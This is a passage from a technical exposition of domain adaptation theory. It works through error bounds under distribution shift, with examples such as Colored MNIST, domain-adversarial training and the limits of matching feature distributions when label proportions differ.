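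If the developer can collect unlabelled data from the test environment, they may be able to learn how to use colour there instead of dropping it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using the stable features to learn how to use the unstable ones. The stable predictor assigns provisional labels to the new images, a second predictor learns from them how colour relates to the label, and a correction accounts for the known error rate of the provisional labels. The two-bit version shows why this can work. In the test environment, the digit and the colour point to different labels in 70% of images, which the developer can count without labels. If the digit is wrong with probability 0.25 and colour with probability $\beta$, independently given the label, they differ with probability $0.25+0.5\,\beta$. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives $\beta=0.9$. Predicting the opposite of the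 colour then has an error rate of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the digit rule.

The calculation fails if the digit's own error rate has changed. Like the paper's proof, it also assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label and the environment. If smudged digits were both harder to read and more often red, the count of disagreements would no longer identify $\beta$. The calculation also requires enough images from the new environment before the first prediction that matters. If a model has to be right on its first day, its developers must still choose between the two rules based on how far they expect colour to shift.

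## The first domain adaptation bound

The calculations on Colored MNIST used labels from both environments, but a developer about to deploy a model often has no labels from the new environment. The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues have separate terms for the change in the inputs and the change in the labels, so unlabelled data can help with the first. A preliminary version of this work, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, appeared in 2006. Researchers still use the theory to justify new methods. For example, *MoASE++* (2026), which keeps adapting a model while it is in use, quotes the simplest of the bounds.

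### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the label is 0 or 1. The *labelling function* of an environment gives, for each input $x$, the probability $f(x)$ that the label is 1. Write $P_X$ and $Q_X$ for the distributions of inputs in training and at test. For a predictor $h$ that outputs 0 or 1, let

$$R_{\text{train}}(h,f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}|h(x)-f(x)|,$$

and let $R_{\text{test}}(h,f)$ be the same average over $Q_X$. With the environment's own labelling function this is the ordinary error rate, because $|h(x)-f(x)|$ is then the probability that the answer $h(x)$ is wrong. With the other environment's function, it is the error rate $h$ would have if the inputs came from one environment and the labels from the other.

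The theorem states that

$$R_{\text{test}}(h)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+d_1(P_X,Q_X)+\min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{P_X}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{test}}|,\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_X}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{test}}|\bigr\},$$

where $d_1$ is the $L^1$ distance, which is twice the TV.

The proof adds and subtracts the training error measured against the test labels:

$$R_{\text{test}}(h)=R_{\text{train}}(h)+\bigl[R_{\text{train}}(h,f_{\text{test}})-R_{\text{train}}(h,f_{\text{train}})\bigr]+\bigl[R_{\text{test}}(h,f_{\text{test}})-R_{\text{train}}(h,f_{\text{test}})\bigr].$$

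In the first bracket the inputs stay the same and only the labels change. At any input, $|h-f_{\text{test}}|$ exceeds $|h-f_{\text{train}}|$ by at most $|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{test}}|$, so the bracket is at most the average of that difference over the training inputs. In the second bracket the labels stay the same and the inputs change:

$$\sum_x\bigl(Q_X(x)-P_X(x)\bigr)\,|h(x)-f_{\text{test}}(x)|\le\sum_x|Q_X(x)-P_X(x)|=d_1(P_X,Q_X).$$

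If we instead add and subtract $R_{\text{test}}(h,f_{\text{train}})$, we get the same bound, except that the labelling functions are compared on the test inputs. The theorem uses the smaller of the two bounds.

The last step loses a factor of 2. The second bracket is the difference between two averages of one function whose range is at most 1, so the basic inequality bounds it by the TV, which is half of $d_1$. The theorem therefore holds with TV in place of $d_1$. *MoASE++* calls its distance term the total variation divergence, and its statement is correct whether that term means TV or $d_1$.

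Even with this correction, separating inputs from labels makes the bound looser. On Colored MNIST, the share of images whose digit and colour indicate the same label falls from 0.675 in the pooled training data to 0.30 at test, so the TV between the input distributions is 0.375. The labelling functions differ by 0.641 on average over the test inputs. The two terms add up to 1.016, whereas the TV between the joint distributions is 0.75.

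### What unlabelled data cannot show

Nobody can estimate the labelling term without labels from the test environment. If the task in the personal mailbox changes from spam to hoaxes, the term may rise from near zero to a large value, but the labelled work mail and the unlabelled personal mail stay the same, and so does any estimate computed from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that no learner with only source data can guarantee a low error on both target problems. Later bounds have the same difficulty. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the labelling term in one family of them as impossible to estimate without target labels.

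Ben-David and colleagues expect the term to be small in practice. This is reasonable for spam, since most people agree on what spam is, but it is still an assumption. A developer who did collect test labels would hardly need the theorem, because 1,000 randomly chosen labelled messages are enough to estimate the filter's error rate to within about three percentage points.

The distance between the inputs doesn't involve labels, but no method can reliably estimate it from samples if the distributions are arbitrary. Comparing the two samples directly fails, as with the photographs from one camera. Suppose an input can take a trillion values. In one case, both environments draw uniformly from all of them, so TV is 0. In the other, a random half of the values belongs to the training environment and the rest to the test environment, so TV is 1. If a developer collects 1,000 inputs from each environment,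 the chance of any repeat is about two in a million in either case, so the developer will almost certainly find 2,000 different values. Because the split is random, the developer can't detect it from those values, and no method can tell a TV of 0 from a TV of 1. Continuous inputs have infinitely many possible values, so no sample size is large enough without a further assumption about the distributions, such as smooth densities.

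### Counting only the differences that a classifier can use

Ben-David and colleagues' second objection to $d_1$ was that it covers every possible event, while a predictor from a limited class can make errors only on certain sets of inputs.

For example, suppose the inputs are the integers from 1 to 1,000. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from the 500 even numbers, and test inputs from the 500 odd numbers. The event "the input is even" has probability 1 in training and 0 at test, so TV is 1, even though every test input is next to a training input. But any interval has nearly the same probability in both environments. Even and odd numbers alternate, so their counts within an interval differ by at most one, and the two probabilities differ by at most 1/500, or 0.002.

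Ben-David and colleagues based their restricted distance on Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, who wanted to detect changes in a stream of data with statistical guarantees. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of predictors under consideration. The *H-delta-H divergence* is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_X,Q_X)=2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|P_X(h\ne h')-Q_X(h\ne h')\bigr|.$$

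The events here are those on which two predictors disagree, because an error is itself a disagreement between a predictor and the truth. If $\mathcal{H}$ consists of the threshold rules on the line, which output 1 above some cut, two rules disagree exactly on the interval between their cuts, and half the divergence is 0.002. If $\mathcal{H}$ also contains a rule that outputs 1 on even points and another that always outputs 0, half the divergence is 1, the same as the TV. The divergence can only grow as the class becomes richer, and the class of neural networks large enough to memorise the even points is very rich.

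For a class of finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence. For a single class, one labels training inputs 0 and test inputs 1, then finds the predictor in the class that best tells them apart. If its error rate is $e$ on samples of equal size, the estimated divergence is $2(1-2e)$, which ranges from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. For the H-delta-H divergence, the search is over functions that mark where two predictors in the class disagree. The bound requires the best separator, which is computationally intractable to find for most useful classes. Any worse separator underestimates the divergence, which can make the bound false.

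The correction for finite samples can also be large. Ben-David and colleagues give it as

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\eta)}{m}}$$

for $m$ unlabelled inputs from each environment, a class of VC dimension $d$ and an allowed failure rate $\eta$. A linear classifier on 1,600 features has a VC dimension of 1,601. With a million inputs from each environment, the correction is about 0.86. Half of that would do, since the theorem halves the divergence but not its correction, but 0.43 is still a lot for an error rate.

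### The best joint error

The restricted divergence leads to a second theorem, which holds for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$:

$$R_{\text{test}}(h)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_X,Q_X)+\lambda^*,\qquad \lambda^*=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl[R_{\text{train}}(h')+R_{\text{test}}(h')\bigr].$$

The last term is the *best joint error*, the lowest sum of training and test error that a single predictor in the class can reach. Papers write it as $\lambda$, but we add a star to distinguish it from the unrelated sensitivity $\lambda(h)$.

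For the proof, let $h^*$ be the predictor that reaches the minimum. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a test input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_{\text{test}}(h)\le R_{\text{test}}(h^*)+Q_X(h\ne h^*)$. By the definition of the divergence, $Q_X(h\ne h^*)$ exceeds $P_X(h\ne h^*)$ by at most half the divergence. Whenever the two disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong, so $P_X(h\ne h^*)\le R_{\text{train}}(h)+R_{\text{train}}(h^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the theorem.

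On the line of 1,000 points, suppose that every point above 500 has label 1 in both environments. A threshold rule with its cut at 521 is wrong on 10 even points and 11 odd ones, so its error rates are 0.020 and 0.022. A cut at 500 makes no errors, so $\lambda^*$ is 0, and the largest gap the bound allows is 0.002, which is the gap between these two rates. But the first theorem allows any error rate.

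Now suppose the odd points have the opposite labels. The unlabelled data look the same as before, but $\lambda^*$ rises to 0.998. The rule with its cut at 500 still has no training error, but it is wrong on every test point. The bound for this rule is 0 + 0.002 + 0.998 = 1, which is again correct. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on choosing models for a robot, describes $\lambda^*$ as the term that absorbs concept shift. The developer still cannot detect this shift without test labels.

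A large $\lambda^*$ makes the bound uninformative, and it also means that no predictor in the class has low error on both the training and test distributions. The two errors sum to at least $\lambda^*$, so each predictor $h$ has a test error of at least $\lambda^*-R_{\text{train}}(h)$. If $\lambda^*$ is 0.5, a model from the class with a training error of 0.05 has a test error of at least 0.45, however similar the training and test inputs are.

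The joint error $\lambda^*$ differs from the irreducible invariant risk, although more training data can remove neither, and *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) calls the joint error an irreducible term. The irreducible invariant risk is the error in one environment of a predictor that may use only stable variables, whereas $\lambda^*$ is the sum of the errors in two environments of a predictor that may use any variables. On Colored MNIST the best rule for the two environments combined is the digit rule, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, twice the irreducible invariant risk. If colour disagreed with the label in only 20% of test images, the colour rule would be the best joint rule and $\lambda^*$ would fall to 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, while the irreducible invariant risk would still be 0.25.

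Adding the two errors makes the bound loose whenever labels are noisy. If two environments are identical and a quarter of the labels in each are flipped at random, the best predictor has an error rate of 0.25 in both, but the second theorem gives a bound of 0.25 + 0 + 0.50 = 0.75. The first theorem is exact in this case because both of its extra terms are zero.

The next table compares the upper limits on test error for the two rules on Colored MNIST, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of all rules on the two bits.

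| | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|
| True test error | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| First theorem, with $d_1$ | 1.541 | 1.641 |
| First theorem, with TV | 1.166 | 1.266 |
| Second theorem | 1.025 | 1.125 |
| Basic inequality on inputs and labels together | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Sensitivity bound | 0.900 | 0.250 |

Every limit from the two theorems is vacuous. Like the basic inequality, the theorems ignore which variables a predictor uses.

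Some papers leave $\lambda^*$ out. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, expects larger models and more data to make the joint errors negligible. This is plausible for questions with one definite answer, but it would not happen on Colored MNIST, where no model of any size can bring $\lambda^*$ below 0.50. A richer class that lowers $\lambda^*$ can also raise the divergence. On the line with reversed labels, a class that can treat even and odd points differently reduces $\lambda^*$ from 0.998 to 0 but increases half the divergence from 0.002 to 1.

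Ben-David and colleagues also ignored $\lambda^*$ when they tested their theory on sentiment classification, because they judged it small enough to neglect. The test environment was text about clothing, and the training environments included books and DVDs. They trained linear classifiers on a weighted mix of many labelled examples from one training environment and a few from the test environment, then compared the test error at each weight with an approximation to their bound. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of guessing between two equally common labels, and they did not offer the values as estimates of the true error. The approximation had a similar shape to the measured error curve, and the weight that minimised it also gave a low error. It is therefore useful for choosing how much to rely on each source of data, although it does not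 guarantee a particular test error.

### Computing the bounds for neural networks

Few researchers have calculated the values of these bounds for a real network. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the complete bound. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without test labels, often a version of $\lambda^*$. The other three avoid such a term only under assumptions about the shift or the class of predictors.

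They computed four bounds, two from the literature and two that they adapted themselves. All four are of the *PAC-Bayes* type, which covers a network drawn at random from a distribution over weights instead of one particular network. The distribution before seeing the data is the prior $\pi$ and the one after training is the posterior $\rho$. One of their adaptations reweights the training examples to resemble the test environment:

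$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}R_{\text{test}}(h)\le\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\hat R^{w}_{\text{train}}(h)+\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\eta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}.$$

Here $\hat R^{w}_{\text{train}}$ is the training error with each example weighted by how much more likely its input is at test than in training, $\beta$ is the largest such weight, and $\gamma$ is a number we choose between 0 and 1. The shift multiplies the sample term by $\beta$. For example, with 50,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 1,000, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\eta=0.01$, the sample term is 0.04 without a shift and 0.44 when $\beta$ is 11.

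Breitholtz and Johansson chose conditions that favour the bounds. Both of their tasks involve only covariate shift, every test input could also occur in training, and $\beta$ is about 11. They also assumed the weights were known exactly. One task was to tell low digits from high ones in a mixture of MNIST and MNIST-M, a version with the digits blended into photographs. In training, MNIST-M supplied 1/12 of the zeros, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines, and the test environment had the complementary images. The other task was to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. The training data combined one collection with a fifth of another (246,072 images in all), and the remaining 89,696 images formed the test environment. They used three network architectures and repeated most experiments with five random seeds.

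With priors chosen before any training, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, and so vacuous. The KL divergence accounted for a large part of this, since a trained network's weights end up far from any prior chosen without data. Centring the prior on the network's weights after one epoch on part of the training data, and calculating the bounds on the rest, made some of them non-vacuous. The tightest was an additive bound that needs test labels for one of its terms, closely followed by the reweighting bound, which needs none. Another bound was dominated from the start by a distance between the raw images, which training cannot reduce.

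These are the most encouraging values for a complete bound of this kind, and they depend on the overlap between environments. In the example with even and odd points there is no overlap, so the weights do not exist. The bounds also did not help in deciding when to stop training, because their lowest values did not coincide with the lowest test error. Part of the looseness does not come from shift. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data even when training and test data have the same distribution.

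### A bound for one classifier

A developer who wants to deploy a particular network doesn't need a guarantee for every predictor in its class. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the network $h$ fixed and measure its training error on held-out data, which avoids the KL term. They then train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with $h$ on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. The *disagreement discrepancy* is

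$$\Delta(h,h')=Q_X(h\ne h')-P_X(h\ne h').$$

If the critic $h'$ were the true labelling rule, $\Delta(h,h')$ would equal the environment gap. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy as the true rule. The test error is then at most the training error plus $\Delta(h,h')$, apart from a correction for finite samples. This bound needs neither $\lambda^*$ nor a search over pairs of predictors. But the assumption is equivalent to the bound, up to the sample correction, which is why their title includes "almost". They justify the assumption by arguing that the critic, unlike the true rule, is chosen to make $h$ fail.

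They argue that bounds based on the H-delta-H divergence are usually vacuous in practice. The divergence reaches its maximum if any pair of predictors disagrees on all the test data and none of the training data, even if neither predictor resembles the network or the true labeling rule. Their bound reaches 1 only if some simple rule fits the training data but disagrees with the network on every test input.

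Their experiments covered 11 image datasets, including satellite and medical images, and five training methods. Two of these methods are domain-adversarial, meaning they train features to make the environment hard to identify from them. They compared the bound at 99% confidence with methods that only estimate the test error. In the table below, *coverage* is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the prediction, and the distance is the average absolute difference between the two.

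| Prediction of test error | Distance, ordinary training | Coverage, ordinary training | Distance, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 26% | 0.081 | 18% |
| Critic on all features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 0.150 | 99% | 0.094 | 75% |
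| Critic on class scores, no sample correction | 0.083 | 76% | 0.064 | 42% |

The confidence-based estimates come closer to the true error but usually underestimate it. The critic that uses only the network's class scores gives a bound that is almost always valid under ordinary training and is about 15 percentage points from the true error on average. Rosenfeld and Garg report that this bound stayed non-vacuous even where accuracy dropped by 70 points. Some of the looseness comes from small test sets. A few had only about 68 images, for which the sample-size correction alone is at least 0.18. The lower coverage for domain-adversarial training was predictable, because features that contain little information about the environment also give the critic little information.

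Later papers have found problems with the critic's training. *ODD* (2025) points out that when environments partly overlap, training the critic to disagree on test inputs also pushes it to disagree on similar training inputs. Its method lets the critic agree where the overlap is high, which produced better critics and tighter bounds in experiments on synthetic two-dimensional data.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a more serious problem that can make the bound too low. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to train on, so Rosenfeld and Garg used a smooth loss instead. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, the critic that minimises this loss need not have the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. An ideal critic disagrees with the network wherever an input is more common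 at test than in training. With ten classes, the smooth loss favours agreement on inputs whose training probability is between 56% and 100% of their test probability. The resulting discrepancy is too small, so a bound that looks tight may be false.

They proposed a loss without this flaw and repeated the original experiments with both the old loss and the new one. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of shift and model. But when they set a low allowed failure rate, the bounds failed more often than allowed with either loss. Rosenfeld and Garg had not seen this in their own check, but they left out the domain-adversarial models, which may explain part of the difference.

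A better loss cannot help if the relation between inputs and labels changes, because the method assumes one labelling rule for both environments. On Colored MNIST, the best possible critic for the colour rule is the digit rule. The two rules disagree on 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so the discrepancy is 0.375. Adding the training error of 0.15 gives a supposed upper bound of 0.525 on the colour rule's test error, but its actual test error is 0.9.

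## Matching feature distributions and its lower bound

A developer cannot change the test environment but can change the representation. Ben-David and colleagues' second theorem holds for features as well as raw inputs, so the distance term shrinks if the features have similar distributions in both environments. Because a developer can estimate the training error and the distance without test labels, many adaptation methods look for features that make both small. But matching the feature distributions can increase the theorem's third term, the best joint error, which also depends on the features.

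### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this idea into a network with three parts. A feature extractor $g$ turns each input $x$ into features $z=g(x)$. A label predictor $h$ computes the label from $z$, and a *discriminator* $d$ computes from the same $z$ the probability that the input came from the test environment. The method needs labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, and it solves

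$$\min_{g,h}\,\max_{d}\;\Bigl[L_{\text{label}}(g,h)-\alpha\bigl(L_{\text{train}}(g,d)+L_{\text{test}}(g,d)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the average logarithmic loss of the label predictor on the training data, the other two terms are the discriminator's average logarithmic losses on inputs from each environment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the matching. Each update changes $h$ to lower the label loss, $d$ to lower the discriminator's loss, and $g$ to lower the label loss and *raise* the discriminator's loss. Ganin and colleagues do this with a layer between $g$ and $d$ that passes the features on unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient passed back to $g$, so ordinary gradient descent can train all three parts together. After training, the developer discards the discriminator.

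The discriminator's success measures the distance between the feature distributions. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, use the same approach with many environments, such as medical studies from different hospitals. For two environments, they show that the best possible discriminator's success rates on the two add up to 1 plus the TV between the features. For example, if a discriminator correctly identifies 80% of training inputs and 70% of test inputs, the TV is at least 0.5. A weak discriminator underestimates the distance. Ganin and colleagues note that the theorem's guarantee holds only if the class of discriminators includes every label predictor under consideration.

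### A perfect match with the wrong labels

The label loss rules out a map that sends every input to the same value, which would match the distributions perfectly but make the features useless. Even so, matched features and a small training error do not together guarantee a small test error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed this with a counterexample on the real line in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

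Training inputs are uniform on $(-1,0)$ and have label 1 above $-\tfrac12$. Test inputs are uniform on $(1,2)$ and have label 1 below $\tfrac32$. A classifier that outputs 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ makes no errors in either environment. A feature extractor that adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input makes both sets of features uniform on $(0,1)$, so no discriminator can separate them. But the label is now 1 above $\tfrac12$ in training and below $\tfrac12$ at test. At every feature value, a classifier is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its training and test errors sum to 1.

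The next table shows how the terms of the upper bounds change, for classifiers that output 1 on an interval and make no training errors. The labelling functions before the map are both the common rule that is right everywhere. (Zhao and colleagues extend each function separately beyond its own environment, which gives a labelling term of 0.5 instead of 0.)

| | Original inputs | Matched features |
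|---|---|---|
| TV between environments | 1 | 0 |
| Difference between labelling functions | 0 | 1 |
| Best joint error $\lambda^*$ | 0 | 1 |
| Limit on test error from either theorem | 1 | 1 |
| Actual test error | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |

The distance term fell by 1, and the term that nobody can estimate without test labels rose by 1. The bounds still held, but a developer who looked only at the measurable terms would see a perfect score for a model that is wrong on every test input.

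A better feature extractor sends each test input $x$ to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$. The features are again uniform on $(0,1)$, and now the label is 1 above $\tfrac12$ in both environments. The training objective has the same value for both maps, since each allows zero training error and leaves no discriminator able to distinguish training features from test features. Identifying the right map requires test labels or a further assumption about which inputs belong together.

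The example is a pure covariate shift in the original inputs, because one rule labels every input correctly. The feature extractor removes this property by giving the same features to inputs with different labels. Luo and Ren (2024) point out in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that a feature map need not preserve the relation between inputs and labels unless it is one-to-one.

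### The lower bound

The two environments in the counterexample have equal shares of positive labels. When the shares differ, matching the feature distributions forces an error even with the best available map. Zhao and colleagues proved this with another distance, but the argument is simplest with TV.

Let $\hat Y=h(g(X))$ be the predicted label. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the true label distributions is at most the length of a path through the predicted ones:

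$$\mathrm{TV}(P_Y,Q_Y)\le\mathrm{TV}(P_Y,P_{\hat Y})+\mathrm{TV}(P_{\hat Y},Q_{\hat Y})+\mathrm{TV}(Q_{\hat Y},Q_Y).$$

TV is the smallest probability with which two linked draws can differ. The true and predicted labels of a random training input are linked draws, and they differ with a probability equal to the training error, so the first term is at most the training error. Likewise, the last term is at most the test error. The middle term compares predictions computed from the features by the same rule in both environments, so the data processing inequality limits it to the TV between the features. Rearranging gives

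$$R_{\text{train}}(h\circ g)+R_{\text{test}}(h\circ g)\ge\mathrm{TV}(P_Y,Q_Y)-\mathrm{TV}(P_Z,Q_Z).$$

Suppose 50% of training labels and 90% of test labels are positive, so the label TV is 0.4. With perfectly matched features, the model predicts "positive" for the same share $s$ of inputs in both environments. Its training error is at least $|s - 0.5|$ and its test error is at least $|s - 0.9|$, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4 for any $s$. A model with a training error of 0.05 therefore has a test error of at least 0.35.

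The same task might be easy without matching. A feature that always equals the label has a TV of 0.4 between the environments and allows zero error in both. If matching removes that difference, the feature can no longer always equal the label. A weak discriminator does not avoid the problem if its class includes the label predictor. If no discriminator in the class can separate the environments, the label predictor must output "positive" at the same rate in both, which is enough to prove the lower bound. Zhao and colleagues also show that using a separate feature extractor for each environment does not help.

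Their own version uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, the average KL divergence from each of two distributions to their equal mixture $M$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. It suits this setting because domain-adversarial training with an unrestricted discriminator minimises the label loss plus a multiple of this divergence between the features. Its square root $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ obeys the triangle inequality, and if the labels are at least as far apart as the features, the same three steps lead to

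$$R_{\text{train}}(h\circ g)+R_{\text{test}}(h\circ g)\ge\tfrac12\bigl(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_Z,Q_Z)\bigr)^2.$$

If labels are 50% positive in one distribution and 90% positive in the other, and the features match perfectly, this bound is 0.073, while the TV version is 0.4. This bound is weaker because its proof uses the square root of each error. Since $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ never exceeds TV, the TV version is at least twice as large whenever the features match exactly.

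Both versions give only necessary conditions. In the counterexample, the label proportions are equal, so both give a lower bound of 0, but the errors sum to 1.

### Digit recognition with unequal labels

Zhao and colleagues tested their prediction on three collections of digit images that differ in the proportions of the ten digits: MNIST, USPS (scanned from mail) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They trained a domain-adversarial network on four pairs of collections and tracked its accuracy on the test collection. For each pair, test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy kept improving.

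Given the lower bound, we would expect this decline if the features were becoming better matched, but the curves do not establish the cause. Features that line up the wrong digits, as in the counterexample, could produce the same pattern. The early rise is also hard to attribute to matching, because the network was still learning to recognise digits.

Two further experiments made the label shift larger. In one, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted the network to all of USPS. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. If all digits were originally equally common, either change would create a label TV of 0.27, so with perfectly matched features the errors would sum to at least 0.27. Averaged over five runs, the decline was stronger than in the original experiments. This supports the label-shift explanation, although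 these experiments also used more powerful networks.

### Matching within each class

The label TV also appears in an upper bound. Luo and Ren split the joint distribution of features and labels into the label distribution and the distribution of features given the label. For a loss of range $B$, the basic inequality then gives

$$|R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}}|\le B\Bigl[\mathrm{TV}(P_Y,Q_Y)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q_Y}\mathrm{TV}(P_{Z|y},Q_{Z|y})\Bigr].$$

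(Luo and Ren include an extra factor of 2, which the basic inequality makes unnecessary.) A feature extractor cannot change the first term, which does not involve the features, but it can reduce the second by making the features of positive examples look alike in both environments, and likewise for negative examples.

This goal conflicts with matching the overall distributions. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of positive labels in training and at test, and suppose that features match within each class, with distribution $F_1$ for positive examples and $F_0$ for negative ones. The two overall distributions differ by

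$$\bigl[qF_1+(1-q)F_0\bigr]-\bigl[pF_1+(1-p)F_0\bigr]=(q-p)(F_1-F_0).$$

If $p\ne q$, this is zero only when $F_1=F_0$, and then the features carry no information about the label. Luo and Ren prove the same conflict for any number of classes, provided that no class's feature distribution is a combination of the others. If 50% of labels are positive in one distribution and 90% in the other, and the features separate the classes perfectly, a discriminator should still detect a TV of 0.4, so a developer who trains until the discriminator fails has matched the feature distributions too closely.

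Reweighting can remove the remaining label term by giving each training example the weight $q_Y(y)/p_Y(y)$, which is 1.8 for positive and 0.2 for negative examples here. If the features match within each class, the weighted training distribution equals the test distribution, so the weighted training risk equals the test risk. Computing the weights requires the test label proportions, which a developer can estimate from unlabelled test data. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive and 20% of negative training examples, and it flags 83% of test inputs. If its rates within each class are the same on the test data, the proportion $q$ of positive test examples satisfies $0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.83$, which gives $q=0.9$.

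Even without weights, label shift alone often does less damage than the upper bound allows. When features are matched within each class, the two classes act like two environments whose proportions change, so the gap is at most the label TV times the difference between the class error rates. The classifier above misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives, so a label TV of 0.4 can change its error rate by at most 0.04. Here its error falls from 0.15 to 0.11.

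Matching the classes is difficult when the test data have no labels. A developer can use the model's predictions in place of labels, but these may be wrong in a way that hides the mismatch. In the counterexample with uniform inputs, the classifier trained on the first map predicts label 1 whenever $z$ exceeds $\tfrac12$. The features with predicted label 1 are uniform on $(\tfrac12,1)$ in both environments, so the features match exactly within each predicted class even though every test prediction is wrong.

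### Equal label proportions with a changed correlation

Under *correlation shift*, the label term disappears from both bounds by definition. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, define correlation shift as a change in how an attribute, such as background or colour, correlates with the label. The label distribution and the distribution of inputs for each combination of label and attribute stay the same. Colored MNIST is an example, since half the labels are positive in every environment.

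Matching overall feature distributions selects the wrong feature there. Half of all images are red in both training and test, so colour by itself has a feature TV of 0. The digit also has a TV of 0, but colour predicts the training labels better. If the feature extractor can keep either bit or both, the domain-adversarial objective is lowest when the extractor keeps colour and drops the digit. The classifier then uses the colour rule, which fails at test. Matching within each label excludes colour but not the digit, because only colour's distribution given the label changes between training and test.

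Yi and colleagues prove that a model has the same risk under every correlation shift if its output is independent of the attribute given the label. To measure how far a model departs from this independence, they take the difference between the highest and lowest average loss across attribute values for each label, then average these differences. This *conditional spurious variation* is a version of sensitivity, and it bounds the environment gap. Unlike the sensitivity bound, this bound has no TV term, because they want it to cover every possible strength of the correlation.

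They add an estimate of this quantity to the training loss and report consistent improvements on two image datasets and two text datasets. The estimate requires examples of every combination of label and attribute. If the attribute wasn't recorded, they use an upper bound instead. Unlike matching to an unlabelled test set, their method needs only labelled training data. However, it protects only against the changes that their definition allows.

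### When matching overall distributions helps

If the labels depend on the *features* in the same way in both environments, the labelling term in the first theorem is zero, and the test error is at most the training error plus the TV between the features. Matching the features then guarantees a low test error when the training error is low. By the lower bound, however, both errors can be small under matching only if the label proportions are nearly equal. Partial matching can be safer, because the lower bound allows zero error as long as the feature TV is at least as large as the label TV.

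Ganin and colleagues give an example where matching feature distributions works well. They generated two crescent-shaped groups of 150 points each, one per label, and rotated a second such set by 35 degrees to make the unlabelled test data. An ordinary network fitted the training points but misclassified some test points, while the domain-adversarial network classified both sets perfectly. The label proportions were equal, and the rotation was presumably small enough that each test crescent stayed closer to the training crescent with the same label than to the other one. On larger tasks, they reported better results than earlier methods for product reviews and several image benchmarks. But as Zhao and colleagues note, the method failed to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, two datasets whose images differ much more.

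Matching can also be unnecessary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*. Inputs lie between −1 and 1, and in both environments those below 0 are labelled positive and those above 0 negative. In training, 10% of inputs are below 0, and at test 90% are. The TV between the two input distributions is 0.8, yet a threshold at 0 makes no errors in either environment. A threshold at 0.01 has error rates of 0.009 in training and 0.001 at test. With perfectly matched features, the two error rates would sum to at least 0.8.

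### Testing whether learned features transfer

Zhang and colleagues proposed to measure directly whether classifiers that do well in training also do well at test. A classifier's *excess risk* in an environment is its risk minus the lowest risk that any classifier in a set $\Gamma$ reaches there. With $\Gamma$ containing the near-optimal training classifiers, their transfer measure is

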